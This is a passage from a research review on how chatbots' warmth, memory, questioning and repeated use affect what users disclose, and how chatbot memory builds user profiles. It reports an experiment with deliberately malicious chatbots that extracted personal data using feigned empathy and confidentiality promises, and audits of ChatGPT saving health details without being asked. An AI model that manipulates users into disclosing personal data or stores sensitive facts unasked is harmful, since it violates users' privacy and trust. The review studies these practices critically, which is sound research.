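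Interviews by Cao and colleagues suggest some reasons why warmth might matter. Almost all of the 21 people interviewed said they had shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked to a chatbot at length about her father's death, and valued how it recalled their earlier conversations and told her that her feelings made sense. Another thought an empathetic chatbot made it easy to give away identifying details without noticing. A third assumed that a company offering an empathetic chatbot would take more care over security, and said he would probably share more for that reason.

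Other interviewees described the opposite effect. One said he could share more with ChatGPT because it had no genuine empathy, so he had nobody to be embarrassed in front of. A few felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then expressed sympathy for their frustration, and one of them said this made her less open.

Interviews are good at turning up reasons that an experimenter might not think to test, such as the assumption about security, but they can't show what the same person would have told a colder chatbot. Disclosure could also prompt the sympathy, because a chatbot has more occasion to express sympathy after someone tells it something sad. A user's most sympathetic conversations would then contain her most personal disclosures even if the sympathy drew out none of them. All 21 people used chatbots for therapy or companionship, among other things, so they may be unusually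 responsive to warmth. Cao and colleagues call their findings exploratory and offer them as hypotheses for experiments to test.

### Memory and repeated use

The most direct test of memory comes from Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people complete five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes with a chatbot, all about their relationships with other people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

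- the control version started afresh every day;
- the memory version received a running summary of the person's earlier sessions;
- the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire that the person had filled in before the study.

Self-reported disclosure rose over the five days in all three groups. After each session, people rated on a seven-point scale whether the conversation had been "intimate or deep", and the rating rose by about 0.11 points a day. Memory did not significantly change the rating or how fast it rose. It also had no effect on answers to a longer questionnaire at the end about disclosures such as people's deepest feelings and things they felt guilty about. Participants did notice the memory, because they rated the version with it as much more personalised than the control.

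The conversation logs gave a slightly different result. The researchers had Google's Gemini model split people's messages into separate statements and pick out those that revealed a feeling, an opinion, a personal experience or a fact about the speaker. The average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 in the control group. After an adjustment for comparing three groups, the p-value was 0.052. This means that if memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 5.2% of the time, just above the conventional 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

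Another test of the same counts gave a clearer result. The count rose by 0.156 a day in the control group and 0.096 a day faster with memory (p = 0.011). Together with the averages, these rates imply a gap between the groups of about 0.1 on the first day, when the chatbot had nothing to remember, and about 0.5 on the fifth, which is the pattern a real effect of memory would produce. Over the same period, the control group's count rose by about 0.6 without memory.

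The team treats the counts as exploratory. They were not among the main outcomes it had publicly registered before the study, and the p-value of 0.011 is not corrected for the other exploratory tests in the paper. The team did correct the registered results for the number of tests. Registration and correction stop researchers from trying many measures and reporting the ones that look significant by chance. If researchers test 20 effects that don't exist, an average of one will be "significant" at the 5% level.

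The counting method is also fairly new. Two people checked Gemini's counts against their own on only 65 messages, none of them from the trial. The messages came from public collections of emotional conversations, counselling exchanges and Reddit confessions. The method counts all disclosures equally, so it measures something closer to breadth than depth. Opinions and personal experiences account for roughly all of the difference between the memory and control groups.

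Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people talking to the version with memory may have shared more without feeling that the conversation was more intimate. Another, simpler possibility is that memory works partly by letting the chatbot ask better questions. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's quarrel with their sister yesterday can ask for an update.

Cox and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which a chatbot's memory made people more worried about privacy but also had benefits. In one, people felt more engaged when the chatbot referred to their previous messages. In the other, long-term memory made the chatbot seem more familiar and encouraged sharing. In the DeepMind trial, however, people with the memory version did not find it significantly creepier than the control, and did not regret sharing information more than the control group did. But the trial's conversations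 stayed on one subject, so the chatbot had little chance to bring up something painful at the wrong moment. Cao and colleagues interviewed a man who had talked to a chatbot about his father's death and disliked that it was still sympathetic when he later asked for a quick answer.

In the DeepMind trial, repeated use had a larger effect than memory, but the evidence for it is weaker in one respect, because everyone came back for five days and there was no comparison group. Participants may have grown used to the chatbot or worked out what sort of conversation the researchers wanted. The topics may also have contributed. The paper's list starts with what makes a relationship healthy in general, and the third topic is boundaries with a particular person in the participant's life. If participants took the topics in that order, they were asked for more personal information in the later sessions.

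Kirk and colleagues' trial provides a partial check because the researchers assigned topics at random. In the first week, people who discussed emotional topics were 4.15 points more comfortable disclosing than people who discussed policy. By the fourth week, the gap was 9.26 points. Practice at talking about personal matters seems to make people much more comfortable doing it than practice at discussing policy does.

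Growing affection for the chatbot probably doesn't explain this. Over the same four weeks, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.70 points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. In the DeepMind trial, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, but the trial's five days may be too short for the novelty to wear off. Disclosure fell in the three-week experiment with Mitsuku, so repetition doesn't guarantee more openness, at least when the replies are poor.

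Repeated use may change people's standards as well as their behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants before and after the five days how acceptable it was to seek advice, care or friendship from AI, and to share intimate information with it. Acceptance rose for all four, and most for sharing intimate information (by 0.74 points, compared with 0.17 for seeking advice). Memory did not significantly affect that increase. Contextual integrity judges a flow of information by the norms people hold, so if the change lasts outside an experiment, companies could benefit from norms that their own products helped to create.

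### Being asked

Of everything these experiments varied, asking had the clearest effect on what people actually disclosed. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, wanted to know whether someone with bad intentions could build a chatbot that collects personal information. They combined three open models with four strategies to make 12 chatbots. The strategies were:

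- ordinary, in which the chatbot just chatted, with no instruction to collect anything;
- direct, in which it openly asked for personal information throughout the conversation;
- help first, in which it dealt with the user's request and then asked;
- empathetic, in which it also helped and asked, but sympathised with the user, validated their feelings, told short stories about other people's similar experiences, and assured them of confidentiality.

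The researchers randomly assigned each of 502 participants to one chatbot and let them talk about any topic they liked. They told participants beforehand only that the study concerned their experience of the chatbot. Afterwards they explained the real purpose and let participants withdraw their data. Software then searched the conversations for 103 types of personal information. Its results agreed well with those of a researcher who read 60 of the conversations.

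The direct and help-first chatbots collected the most personal information, with no significant difference between them. The empathetic chatbots collected significantly less than either, but significantly more than the ordinary ones, which mostly collected almost nothing. The direct, help-first and empathetic chatbots asked for information about equally often, so sympathy and the features that came with it, rather than fewer requests, appear to have reduced the number of facts people gave.

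The type of question may explain part of this. Direct chatbots tended to go through standard details, such as where someone lived and then which city, while empathetic chatbots asked about the problem the person had raised. One participant who wanted honeymoon advice told an empathetic chatbot about a partner they had met at 16, a family wedding planned at the beach, and a mother who opposed the match. A count of facts could easily rank that below a list of name, age, city and job. Across the experiment, people most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health, so "most data" here largely means the sort of details people write on forms.

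Differences between the models also suggest that asking questions was the main cause of disclosure. The Mistral model usually asked for information in the first two or three exchanges, then mostly just answered questions, and it collected the least information. The largest Llama model collected the most. It often put several questions in one message, and people complained that it asked for too much. It was also better at conversation than the smaller models, so its questions may not be the only reason it collected more.

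Participants who talked to the direct and help-first chatbots, which collected the most data, were more likely to say afterwards that they had given false or incomplete information. To check these answers, the researchers compared a sample of conversations with the demographic records of Prolific, the platform that had supplied the participants. They could verify 61 cases, and in 57 the person had accurately reported whether they had lied. Of the 40 people with confirmed false data, 33 had talked to a direct or help-first chatbot, four to an empathetic one and three to an ordinary one. The direct and help-first chatbots' lead therefore includes some false information, and Zhan and colleagues don't report how much of the lead would remain without it.

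People also rated the direct and help-first chatbots as greater privacy risks, and thought their questions were less relevant and less justified. They expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with direct chatbots and a fifth of those with help-first ones. One person said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." By contrast, people trusted the empathetic chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones, and found their requests about equally justified. The main complaint, from a few people, was that the stories about other people's experiences were inauthentic. This fits earlier work cited by Oh and colleagues, which found that a chatbot's own disclosures help only when they seem relevant and appropriate.

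These results don't isolate the effect of sympathy, because the empathetic chatbots also promised confidentiality, which would make people feel safer even if stated curtly. In the privacy calculus, the promise directly lowers a user's estimate of p₂, the chance that the information reaches someone else. The experiment also had no chatbot that sympathised without asking for anything, so it can't show whether warmth alone would have drawn out more information than the ordinary chatbots did.

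The researchers also gave 50 new participants a web form, which they could fill in if they wished to get a more personalised chat. Only 12 of them (24%) disclosed anything. In the comparison groups, which had talked to the largest Llama model, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the help-first version and 40 of 43 to the empathetic version. Three people completed every field of the form, and all three gave false information.

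Asking within a conversation evidently gets many more people to respond than a form does, but the two differed in several ways. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, while someone chatting has to ignore or refuse a question. The form also asked for everything at once, before people had received any help. And the researchers chose the two chatbots because they had been among the most successful. These factors are unlikely to account for the whole gap between 24% and more than 90%, but they make its cause uncertain. Sympathy is unlikely to be the cause, because the help-first chatbot got as many people to disclose without it.

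### The claim that empathy collected the most

The empathetic chatbot collected the least personal data of the three asking strategies, though a reader of the paper's abstract could conclude otherwise. The abstract describes the social strategies as "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks", and an early summary in the paper links them with collecting more personal data. "Most effective" would be wrong as a statement about quantity, but it is defensible as an overall judgment, since someone who wants accurate information without arousing suspicion might well prefer the empathetic chatbot.

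King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), makes the misreading easier. It calls the empathetic strategies the most effective at extracting information but does not mention that the other two strategies collected more. It also reports that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information.

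That figure does not appear in the paper. The press release applies it to malicious chatbots in general, so it does not estimate the effect of empathy, and "up to" suggests that it is the most extreme of several comparisons. The ratio also depends heavily on the baseline. An increase from 0.2 facts to 2.5 is 12.5-fold, as is an increase from 2 to 25. Because the ordinary chatbots collected close to nothing, even a modest number of extra facts would produce a large ratio.

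### The ingredients compared

None of these experiments varied tone, personal questions and memory together over several weeks while measuring how much people disclosed and whether it was true. The table therefore draws on studies that used different measures. The evidence is strongest for the effect of personal questions, because Zhan and colleagues varied them at random and recorded what people typed. Warmth has a better-established effect on how people feel about the conversation than on how much they reveal. A company that removed unnecessary questions but kept the sympathy would probably collect much less personal information, but its users might still trust it more than its data practices justify.

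| Ingredient | Effect on amount disclosed | Effect on truthfulness | Effect on perceived risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone alone | Unclear; slightly more comfort with disclosing in the trial by Kirk and colleagues | Not tested | Interviewees differ; some feel safer | Good for closeness, weak for amount |
| Deeper questions or personal topics | More disclosure, and more comfort with it | Not tested | Not tested | Moderate; two randomised studies with different measures |
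| Asking directly, or after giving help | Largest increase | More false and incomplete answers | Higher | Good for a single conversation; one large experiment by Zhan and colleagues |
| Asking with empathy and a promise of confidentiality | Large increase, but smaller than from the other two ways of asking | About as truthful as with an ordinary chatbot | Lower than with the other two ways of asking | Good for the combination; can't isolate the empathy |
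| Memory | None in self-reports; perhaps a small increase in counts | Not tested | No clear change in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues; more concern in earlier studies | Good for self-reports, exploratory for counts |
| Repeated use | Increase over five days with a language model; decrease over three weeks with Mitsuku | Not tested | Not tested directly; sharing comes to seem more acceptable | Moderate; no comparison group for repetition in the five-day trial |

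## What people tell chatbots in ordinary use

The participants in these experiments knew that researchers would study what they typed, and most had not chosen the chatbot they talked to. Conversations that people have for their own reasons are harder to study because chatbot companies hold them. Outside researchers depend on users to share copies, which have become much more complete since 2023.

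### The first public collections

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) analysed about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through the browser extension ShareGPT, perhaps without expecting the public to see them. The researchers used software to pick out conversations likely to contain identifying details, read 200 of them, and found real identifying details in 106. Because of this selection, the result is not a rate for ordinary use. Users pasted in whole tables of data, emails with other people's names and phone numbers, and code with phone numbers still in it. One user asked ChatGPT to act as a therapist and gave more specific details each time it offered advice.

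In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to a chatbot in return for sharing what they typed. Software found identifying details in over 70% of a sample of 5,000 English conversations, though many were names in stories and may have been fictional. A language model found other sensitive information, such as drug use or sexual preferences, in almost 15%. About half of the translation requests contained identifying details, presumably because people paste in real letters and documents.

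WildChat's users knew from the start that others would read their conversations. Some may have held back, while others may have used the service for things they would not want linked to their own account. Most had only one conversation, so the collection is of little use for studying how a person's habits change.

### Three hundred donated histories

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, avoided much of this by asking for conversations people had already had. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The team recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, showed them how to request their files, and paid each $5 for their conversations. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. All had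 at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so they used ChatGPT more than many people do.

The files contained 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, with 825,000 turns (a turn is one user message and its reply). People who regretted revealing something could delete it before donating their chat histories, or choose not to donate, so the histories may understate the most embarrassing disclosures.

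There were too many conversations to read by hand, so the team used GPT-4o to label them. To identify personal data, they gave it only the users' messages. It marked each turn that contained personal data under the GDPR's definition, which includes names, locations and salaries, and recorded the type, including special categories such as health. The researchers also labelled 262 turns by hand and found that the model's personal data labels were correct 79% of the time, so small differences between groups may be unreliable.

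Personal data appeared in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. The most frequent types were locations (12.9%), family and friends (12.8%), health (11.7%), business or projects (11.5%), and personal views and feelings (10.7%). The paper describes these as percentages of turns, but they are probably percentages of the turns that contained personal data, because they add up to almost 60%, which is hard to reconcile with personal data appearing in only 22% of turns. If so, people mentioned their health in about 2.6% of all turns and their family or friends in about 2.8%. The average participant had about 2,750 turns, so about 70 of them would mention health.

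### Money

Financial information was less common in the donated histories, although finance was the second most popular topic, at 9.4% of conversations, after health at 10.1%. Participants asked about tax, credit and investments, and many such questions don't require personal figures.

Zaman and Garimella (2026) provide a better estimate in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from more than 1,000 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and used a language model to check 1.24 million messages for personal information. The model found it in 34.5% of the messages and sorted it into 20 categories. The table gives some of the results, with each category's share of all messages calculated from the published figures.

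| Category | Share of messages with personal information | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Mental state, personality and mood | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Physical health and diagnosis | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Sexual and dating activities | 1.7% | 0.6% |
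| Mental health | 1.4% | 0.5% |

People therefore disclosed something about their wealth or salary in about one message in 50, more often than they disclosed a physical illness. In Pakistan the share was higher, at 8.2% of the messages with personal information. The categories add up to 100%, which suggests that each message was counted in only one. The message from the woman with bipolar disorder and rent arrears would count under health or money but not both, so both figures are probably somewhat low.

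### Growth over time

Karnam and colleagues found that the share of participants who revealed personal data rose from between 60% and 70% early in the period to over 90% after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Each person's disclosures also became more varied, with an index of variety rising from about 1.2 in 2023 to 1.8.

This could mean that people came to trust ChatGPT more, but they may simply have used it more. If every message had a 22% chance of containing personal data, a person who sent four messages in a month would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.78⁴) of disclosing something, and a person who sent ten would have a 92% chance. Real disclosures cluster in particular conversations, so reaching these percentages would take more messages, but the percentage of people who disclose at least once can still rise a lot without anyone becoming more open. More messages would also tend to produce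 more variety.

The histories that Zaman and Garimella collected support this more cautious reading. The median user first disclosed something within the first 14% of their messages, and on average 52% of a person's disclosures came in the first half of their history. If people became steadily more willing to disclose, most disclosures would come in the second half. This result differs from the five-day Google DeepMind trial, in which disclosure rose daily, perhaps because people get used to a chatbot within days and then settle into a habit. The two groups of donors also lived in different countries, so the American and European users could still have opened up over time.

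### Companion talk and humanlike replies

GPT-4o also labelled ChatGPT's role in each turn as advisor (47.6% of turns), assistant (38.1%) or companion, meaning a social or emotional partner (14.2%). More than 35% of companion turns contained personal data, compared with 18% to 20% of advisor and assistant turns.

The difference was smaller for humanlike language. Users' messages contained personal data in 26% of turns when ChatGPT wrote in a humanlike way and 20% when it did not. There are two common ways to express this difference. The ratio of the percentages is 26/20, or 1.3, so personal data was 30% more likely in the humanlike turns. An odds ratio instead compares the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

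(0.26/0.74) / (0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.351/0.25 ≈ 1.4

Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. But an odds ratio of 1.4 does not mean "40% more likely", and the gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of percentages can be much larger than it is in that case. The companion comparison is roughly 35% against 19%, which gives a ratio of 1.8 but an odds ratio of 2.3.

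Neither comparison shows that warmth makes people disclose. In the humanlike comparison, each reply comes after the message it is paired with, so the reply can't have prompted the disclosure in that message. The "humanlike" label also covers much more than warmth. Two-thirds of the humanlike replies used first-person language such as "I", and only 9% contained relationship-building language such as "I am so sorry you are going through this".

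The main problem in interpreting disclosure in companion conversations is that the topic can affect both the type of conversation people choose and what they disclose. Someone who wants to discuss a divorce is likely to choose a companionable conversation and to disclose the divorce. Mental health accounted for 24% of companion conversations, and more than half of all mental health conversations contained personal data.

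A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose people disclose something in 55% of turns on intimate topics and 15% of turns on other topics, whatever role the chatbot plays. If half of companion turns and a tenth of non-companion turns concern intimate topics, 35% of companion turns will contain disclosures (0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 15%), against 19% of non-companion turns (0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 15%). This matches the real gap, even though the example assumes that companionship itself has no effect.

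GPT-4o may have labeled some turns as companionship partly because the user was confiding in ChatGPT, which would make the link between companionship and disclosure circular. Role-play made up 43% of companion conversations, so some of the "personal data" may belong to invented characters.

Other studies support the idea that replies depend on users and what they discuss. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared 195 people who had at least moderate symptoms of depression with 571 who had fewer. Those with more symptoms disclosed more and sought support in 11.3% of conversations, compared with 5.3% for the others. ChatGPT also seemed to agree with them more uncritically, but this difference did not hold up once the researchers adjusted for topic, model and personal characteristics.

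Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, point out that the depth of disclosure, the topic, the order and the length tend to change together in natural conversations. They therefore wrote software that played the user and controlled how much it disclosed. Models could reply differently depending on how much the simulated user had disclosed earlier, even when the latest message was equally intimate. They differed particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view.

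Karnam and colleagues also found that about 60% of conversations in which the user followed ChatGPT's suggestions or answered its requests for information contained personal data, against about 40% of those in which the user did not follow ChatGPT's attempts to steer. This link has more to do with asking than with warmth. The difference is partly true by definition, because a user who supplies a requested personal detail counts on both measures. But it suggests that the questions that worked so well in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues also matter in everyday use. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% after it.

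Much disclosure involves no intimacy. More than half of the conversations about job searches and drafting emails contained personal data, about the same share as conversations about health (51%). A cover letter needs a work history, and an email often names the people involved. Users would probably give a colder chatbot nearly all of this information too, because they cannot complete the task without it.

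### What people say they hold back

People describe themselves as fairly guarded when researchers ask them. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 American chatbot users recruited through social media and acquaintances. When asked what they would hesitate to share with a chatbot, 94.8% chose credit card numbers, 91.4% social security numbers and 70.0% medical information. Only 28.8% chose income, and 18.7% sexual orientation.

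The low figure for income is surprising. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *'AI is from the devil.' Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing*, surveyed 422 people in several countries, including 138 who used only online chatbot services. Of these, 74% were at least moderately worried about a service having details of their wealth, and 62% had never shared any. The difference may be due to how the questions were asked. Gumusel and colleagues listed income with credit card and social security numbers, and it looks harmless by comparison, while Zufferey and colleagues asked people to rate each type of data separately. "Wealth" may also suggest savings and debts, which people may guard more closely than a salary.

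Zufferey and colleagues also surveyed people who used online chatbots and ran one on their own computer. Half of them gave privacy as a reason for running their own, yet as a group they shared more with online services than did people who used only those services. About 80% had told an online service something about their mental health, compared with 46% of the others. They also used online services more often and for more purposes, which gave them more occasions to disclose.

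People may also not notice what they reveal. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Among those who used them in their leisure time, 37% said they entered no sensitive information. Grosse and Ebert note that someone who asks what to do about their depression may not think of this as sharing sensitive data. People probably recognise a card number as sensitive more easily than a sentence about their life, so the surveys may underestimate the disclosures that matter most.

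### What users think happens to it

Grosse and Ebert found in 2024 that 54% of these British users did not know that companies could use their conversations to improve a model, and 76.5% were unsure whether they could opt out. The Americans surveyed by Gumusel and colleagues were distrustful but not well informed. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 1.98 with the statement that chatbots handle their data securely and responsibly, and 2.38 with the statement that they themselves review the privacy policy.

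*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) describes interviews with 18 women who used chatbots for sexual and reproductive health information. All were unsure what the companies did with their data. Seventeen thought it went mainly to the company behind the chatbot, eight mentioned the government or the police, and five mentioned other companies that might buy it or use it for advertising. In a study of people using Microsoft's Copilot, *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), no participant asked the chatbot what would happen to the data they gave it.

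People are more cautious when a company asks for a large collection of data at once. The respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their emails, search history or devices, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. Yet a long chat history can contain much of the same information, disclosed one message at a time.

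About half of the users surveyed by Zufferey and colleagues said privacy problems could make them stop using chatbots. Some cited the possibility that the service would store their personal data, which many services already do.

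## How a remark becomes a stored profile

A chatbot's memory feature relies on stored notes and does not change the model. When a user mentions a divorce in January, the model or another program writes a note about it. The model can refer to the divorce in March only because other software has added that note to its context.

### Saving, summarising and reusing

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of separate notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT saved these notes. When a message seemed useful for later, the model sent a sentence such as "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation" to a tool named "bio", which added it to the user's list. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something, but it could also save a note without being asked.

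OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, explains the system that has since become standard. A background process combines many past conversations into a broader account of the user, without waiting for a cue such as "remember". An early version had supplemented the notes since April 2025. The process also updates this account, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. It does not always succeed. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's score for long-term accuracy in OpenAI's own tests rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

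Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, saves short files on separate topics while the user is still chatting. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says this is on by default for individual users and that Claude saves things "on its own" as well as on request. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* says Gemini also remembers details and preferences from past chats by default.

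In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude would not store information about subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user turned this on. Users who turn it on see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. Claude never saves some facts, including criminal history and immigration status. Google promises less in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, which says Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about matters such as health.

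OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user explicitly asks, but its *Memory in ChatGPT* page warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Both can be true, because training a model not to do something doesn't guarantee that it never will, but only the warning would lead a user to check what ChatGPT has remembered.

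Users can see some of what the companies store. Claude's settings list every topic in its memory. ChatGPT's settings show a summary, which OpenAI says may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. ChatGPT looks for stored information when this seems likely to improve the answer, rather than searching a user's whole history before each reply. It may also use a remembered detail, such as a diet, to word a web search. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources below the reply, but the list may be incomplete.

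### What deleting a chat leaves behind

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete both the memory and the original chat, then remove the fact from the summary and from any other chats, files and connected apps that contain it. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but does not delete the source. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and ChatGPT can draw on them again if the user turns memory back on.

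Under Claude's older memory system, deleting a conversation removed its contents from memory within 24 hours. Under the new one, Anthropic says, the related memory entries remain until the user deletes them individually. This may be because a file on one topic can draw on many conversations. A person who deletes an embarrassing chat therefore has to know to delete the related memory entries too.

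### What ChatGPT saved without being asked

Three groups have examined real ChatGPT memories, all from the older system that saved them as separate notes. Dash and colleagues studied 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, and 65 of them had memories. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, made a quick first analysis of what appear to be the same donors' memories.

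| Audit | Users with memories | Entries | Saved on request | How it identified requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 65 | 2,050 | 4% | Keywords |
| Zaman and Hoque | 766 | 7,051 | 4.64% | Keywords, allowing for typing errors |
| Garimella | 766 | 12,112 | 0.6% | GPT-5's judgment |

Zaman and Hoque seem to have fewer entries than Garimella because they grouped the notes from each conversation. To find requests, they searched the message just before each save for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages. They also accepted phrases with at least 80% similarity in spelling, so "rember this" would count.

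The conclusion that ChatGPT saved most memories unasked holds despite the errors in keyword matching. Keyword matching can wrongly count "note that the essay is due on Friday" as a request to save something, and it can miss "from now on, call me Sam". But for even half of the entries to have been requested, it would have to miss about ten requests for every one it found.

Dash and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI already stated on its help page that ChatGPT might save details "without you needing to ask". Zaman and Hoque therefore overstate the conflict between this practice and the company's promise of user control. The stronger conflict is with OpenAI's statement on the same page that ChatGPT did not proactively remember sensitive information, since 35% of the participants in Dash and colleagues' study had health information in memory.

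About 65% of the entries that Garimella examined held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. The rest included 23 medical records, some with exact drug names and doses, and a student's database password.

### Health in 179,057 conversations

Zaman and Hoque also measured how much health information people disclosed. Their 1,057 donors had 179,057 conversations with ChatGPT up to February 2026. The researchers used Llama 3.3, an open language model, to sort any health disclosures in the users' messages into seven categories and score the privacy risk from 1 to 5. The model detected personal health data in 21.31% of conversations and a high or extreme risk in 3.62%. The high-risk share was 5.5% in Brazil and 3.2% to 3.4% in the other three countries.

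Roughly two-thirds of the conversations labelled as containing "personal health data" contained only background details, such as diet and exercise habits, or an age or occupation that gave context to a health question. The categories that matter most are symptoms (16.02% of the health conversations), named hospitals or doctors (8.57%), stigmatised conditions such as mental illness or HIV (8.13%), and patient numbers or similar identifiers (under 2%). Together they make up about 7% of all conversations.

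Even this figure depends on the model's instructions. The researchers told it to assume that anyone who mentioned a symptom or drug was describing their own health unless they said otherwise, so a parent asking about "a fever of 39 degrees" would count as ill. Two researchers checked 200 of the model's decisions and agreed with 94% of them, but they were reviewing its answers and explanations, which makes agreement easier to reach than if they had labeled the cases independently.

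Some counts, however, are probably too low, because software had replaced names, places and phone numbers with neutral labels before the analysis. This protected the donors, but it also removed much of the information the model needed to recognise a hospital or an identifiable patient. The risk scores are therefore based on partly censored conversations, while ChatGPT had received the uncensored ones.

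The results for memory are harder to accept. The model found health disclosures in 41.11% of memory entries but gave 81.69% of entries the lowest risk score, which is supposed to mean no personal health data. At least 1,608 of the 2,899 "health" entries must have received that score. Dash and colleagues, who used the categories in European law, found health information in only about 4% of entries. The two studies' populations differ, but their different definitions more likely explain the tenfold gap.

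### How a symptom becomes a trait

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. Part of this happens through grammar. Someone might write, "I've been coughing since Tuesday and I was a bit feverish last night." One of the paper's example entries reads, "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". The entry is in the present tense, with no start date or sign of when it will stop being true. If the user asks about exercise six months later, the model may treat them as having a chronic chest complaint.

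The paper does not establish how often this happens, and the researchers did not count conversions. Readers can't compare the memory entries with the original messages, because the paper doesn't show them side by side and a language model replaced the identifying details in its examples with invented ones. Symptoms made up 16.02% of health disclosures in conversations but 4.31% of those in memory, which does not suggest that memory favours them. The share of high-risk entries (3.63%) was almost identical to the share of high-risk conversations. Some symptoms may have moved into other categories when ChatGPT rewrote them, but this would be hard to detect because none of the seven categories is specifically for diagnoses.

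OpenAI accepts that saved notes go out of date and gives this as a reason for the new system. It is unknown whether the background process handles illness better than the notes did. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they know, the files users can download no longer include memory entries, so researchers can't simply repeat the audit.

Dash and colleagues tried to measure how faithful the entries were. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories. GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as statements or paraphrases of what the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

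These tests check whether the conversation supports the entry, but they are much less sensitive to what the entry leaves out. If a user writes "my doctor wondered about diabetes but the test was negative" and the stored entry is "User discussed diabetes with doctor", every important word in the entry has a source and it would do well on word overlap, even though it omits the negative result.

### What a model can work out

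A profile can contain facts that the user never stated. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 Reddit comments and asked it to infer the writers' traits, such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre closely associated with Melbourne.

Users can reveal their health or income without stating it. A person who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium probably takes lithium, which doctors prescribe mainly for bipolar disorder. A person who mentions night shifts, a bus pass and a shop that sells yesterday's bread at half price has narrowed the range of their likely income.

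Weak clues become strong when there are many of them. If the clues are independent, the odds that a person has some trait are

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is the probability that someone with the trait would make a given remark, divided by the probability that someone without it would. Suppose the odds that a user lives in a certain city start at 1 to 100, and the user makes five remarks that a resident is three times as likely to make as a non-resident. The odds rise to 243 to 100, a probability of about 71%, even though no single remark reveals much. Real clues overlap, so the odds usually rise more slowly. A language model doesn't perform this calculation explicitly, but the associations it has learned from text can have a similar effect.

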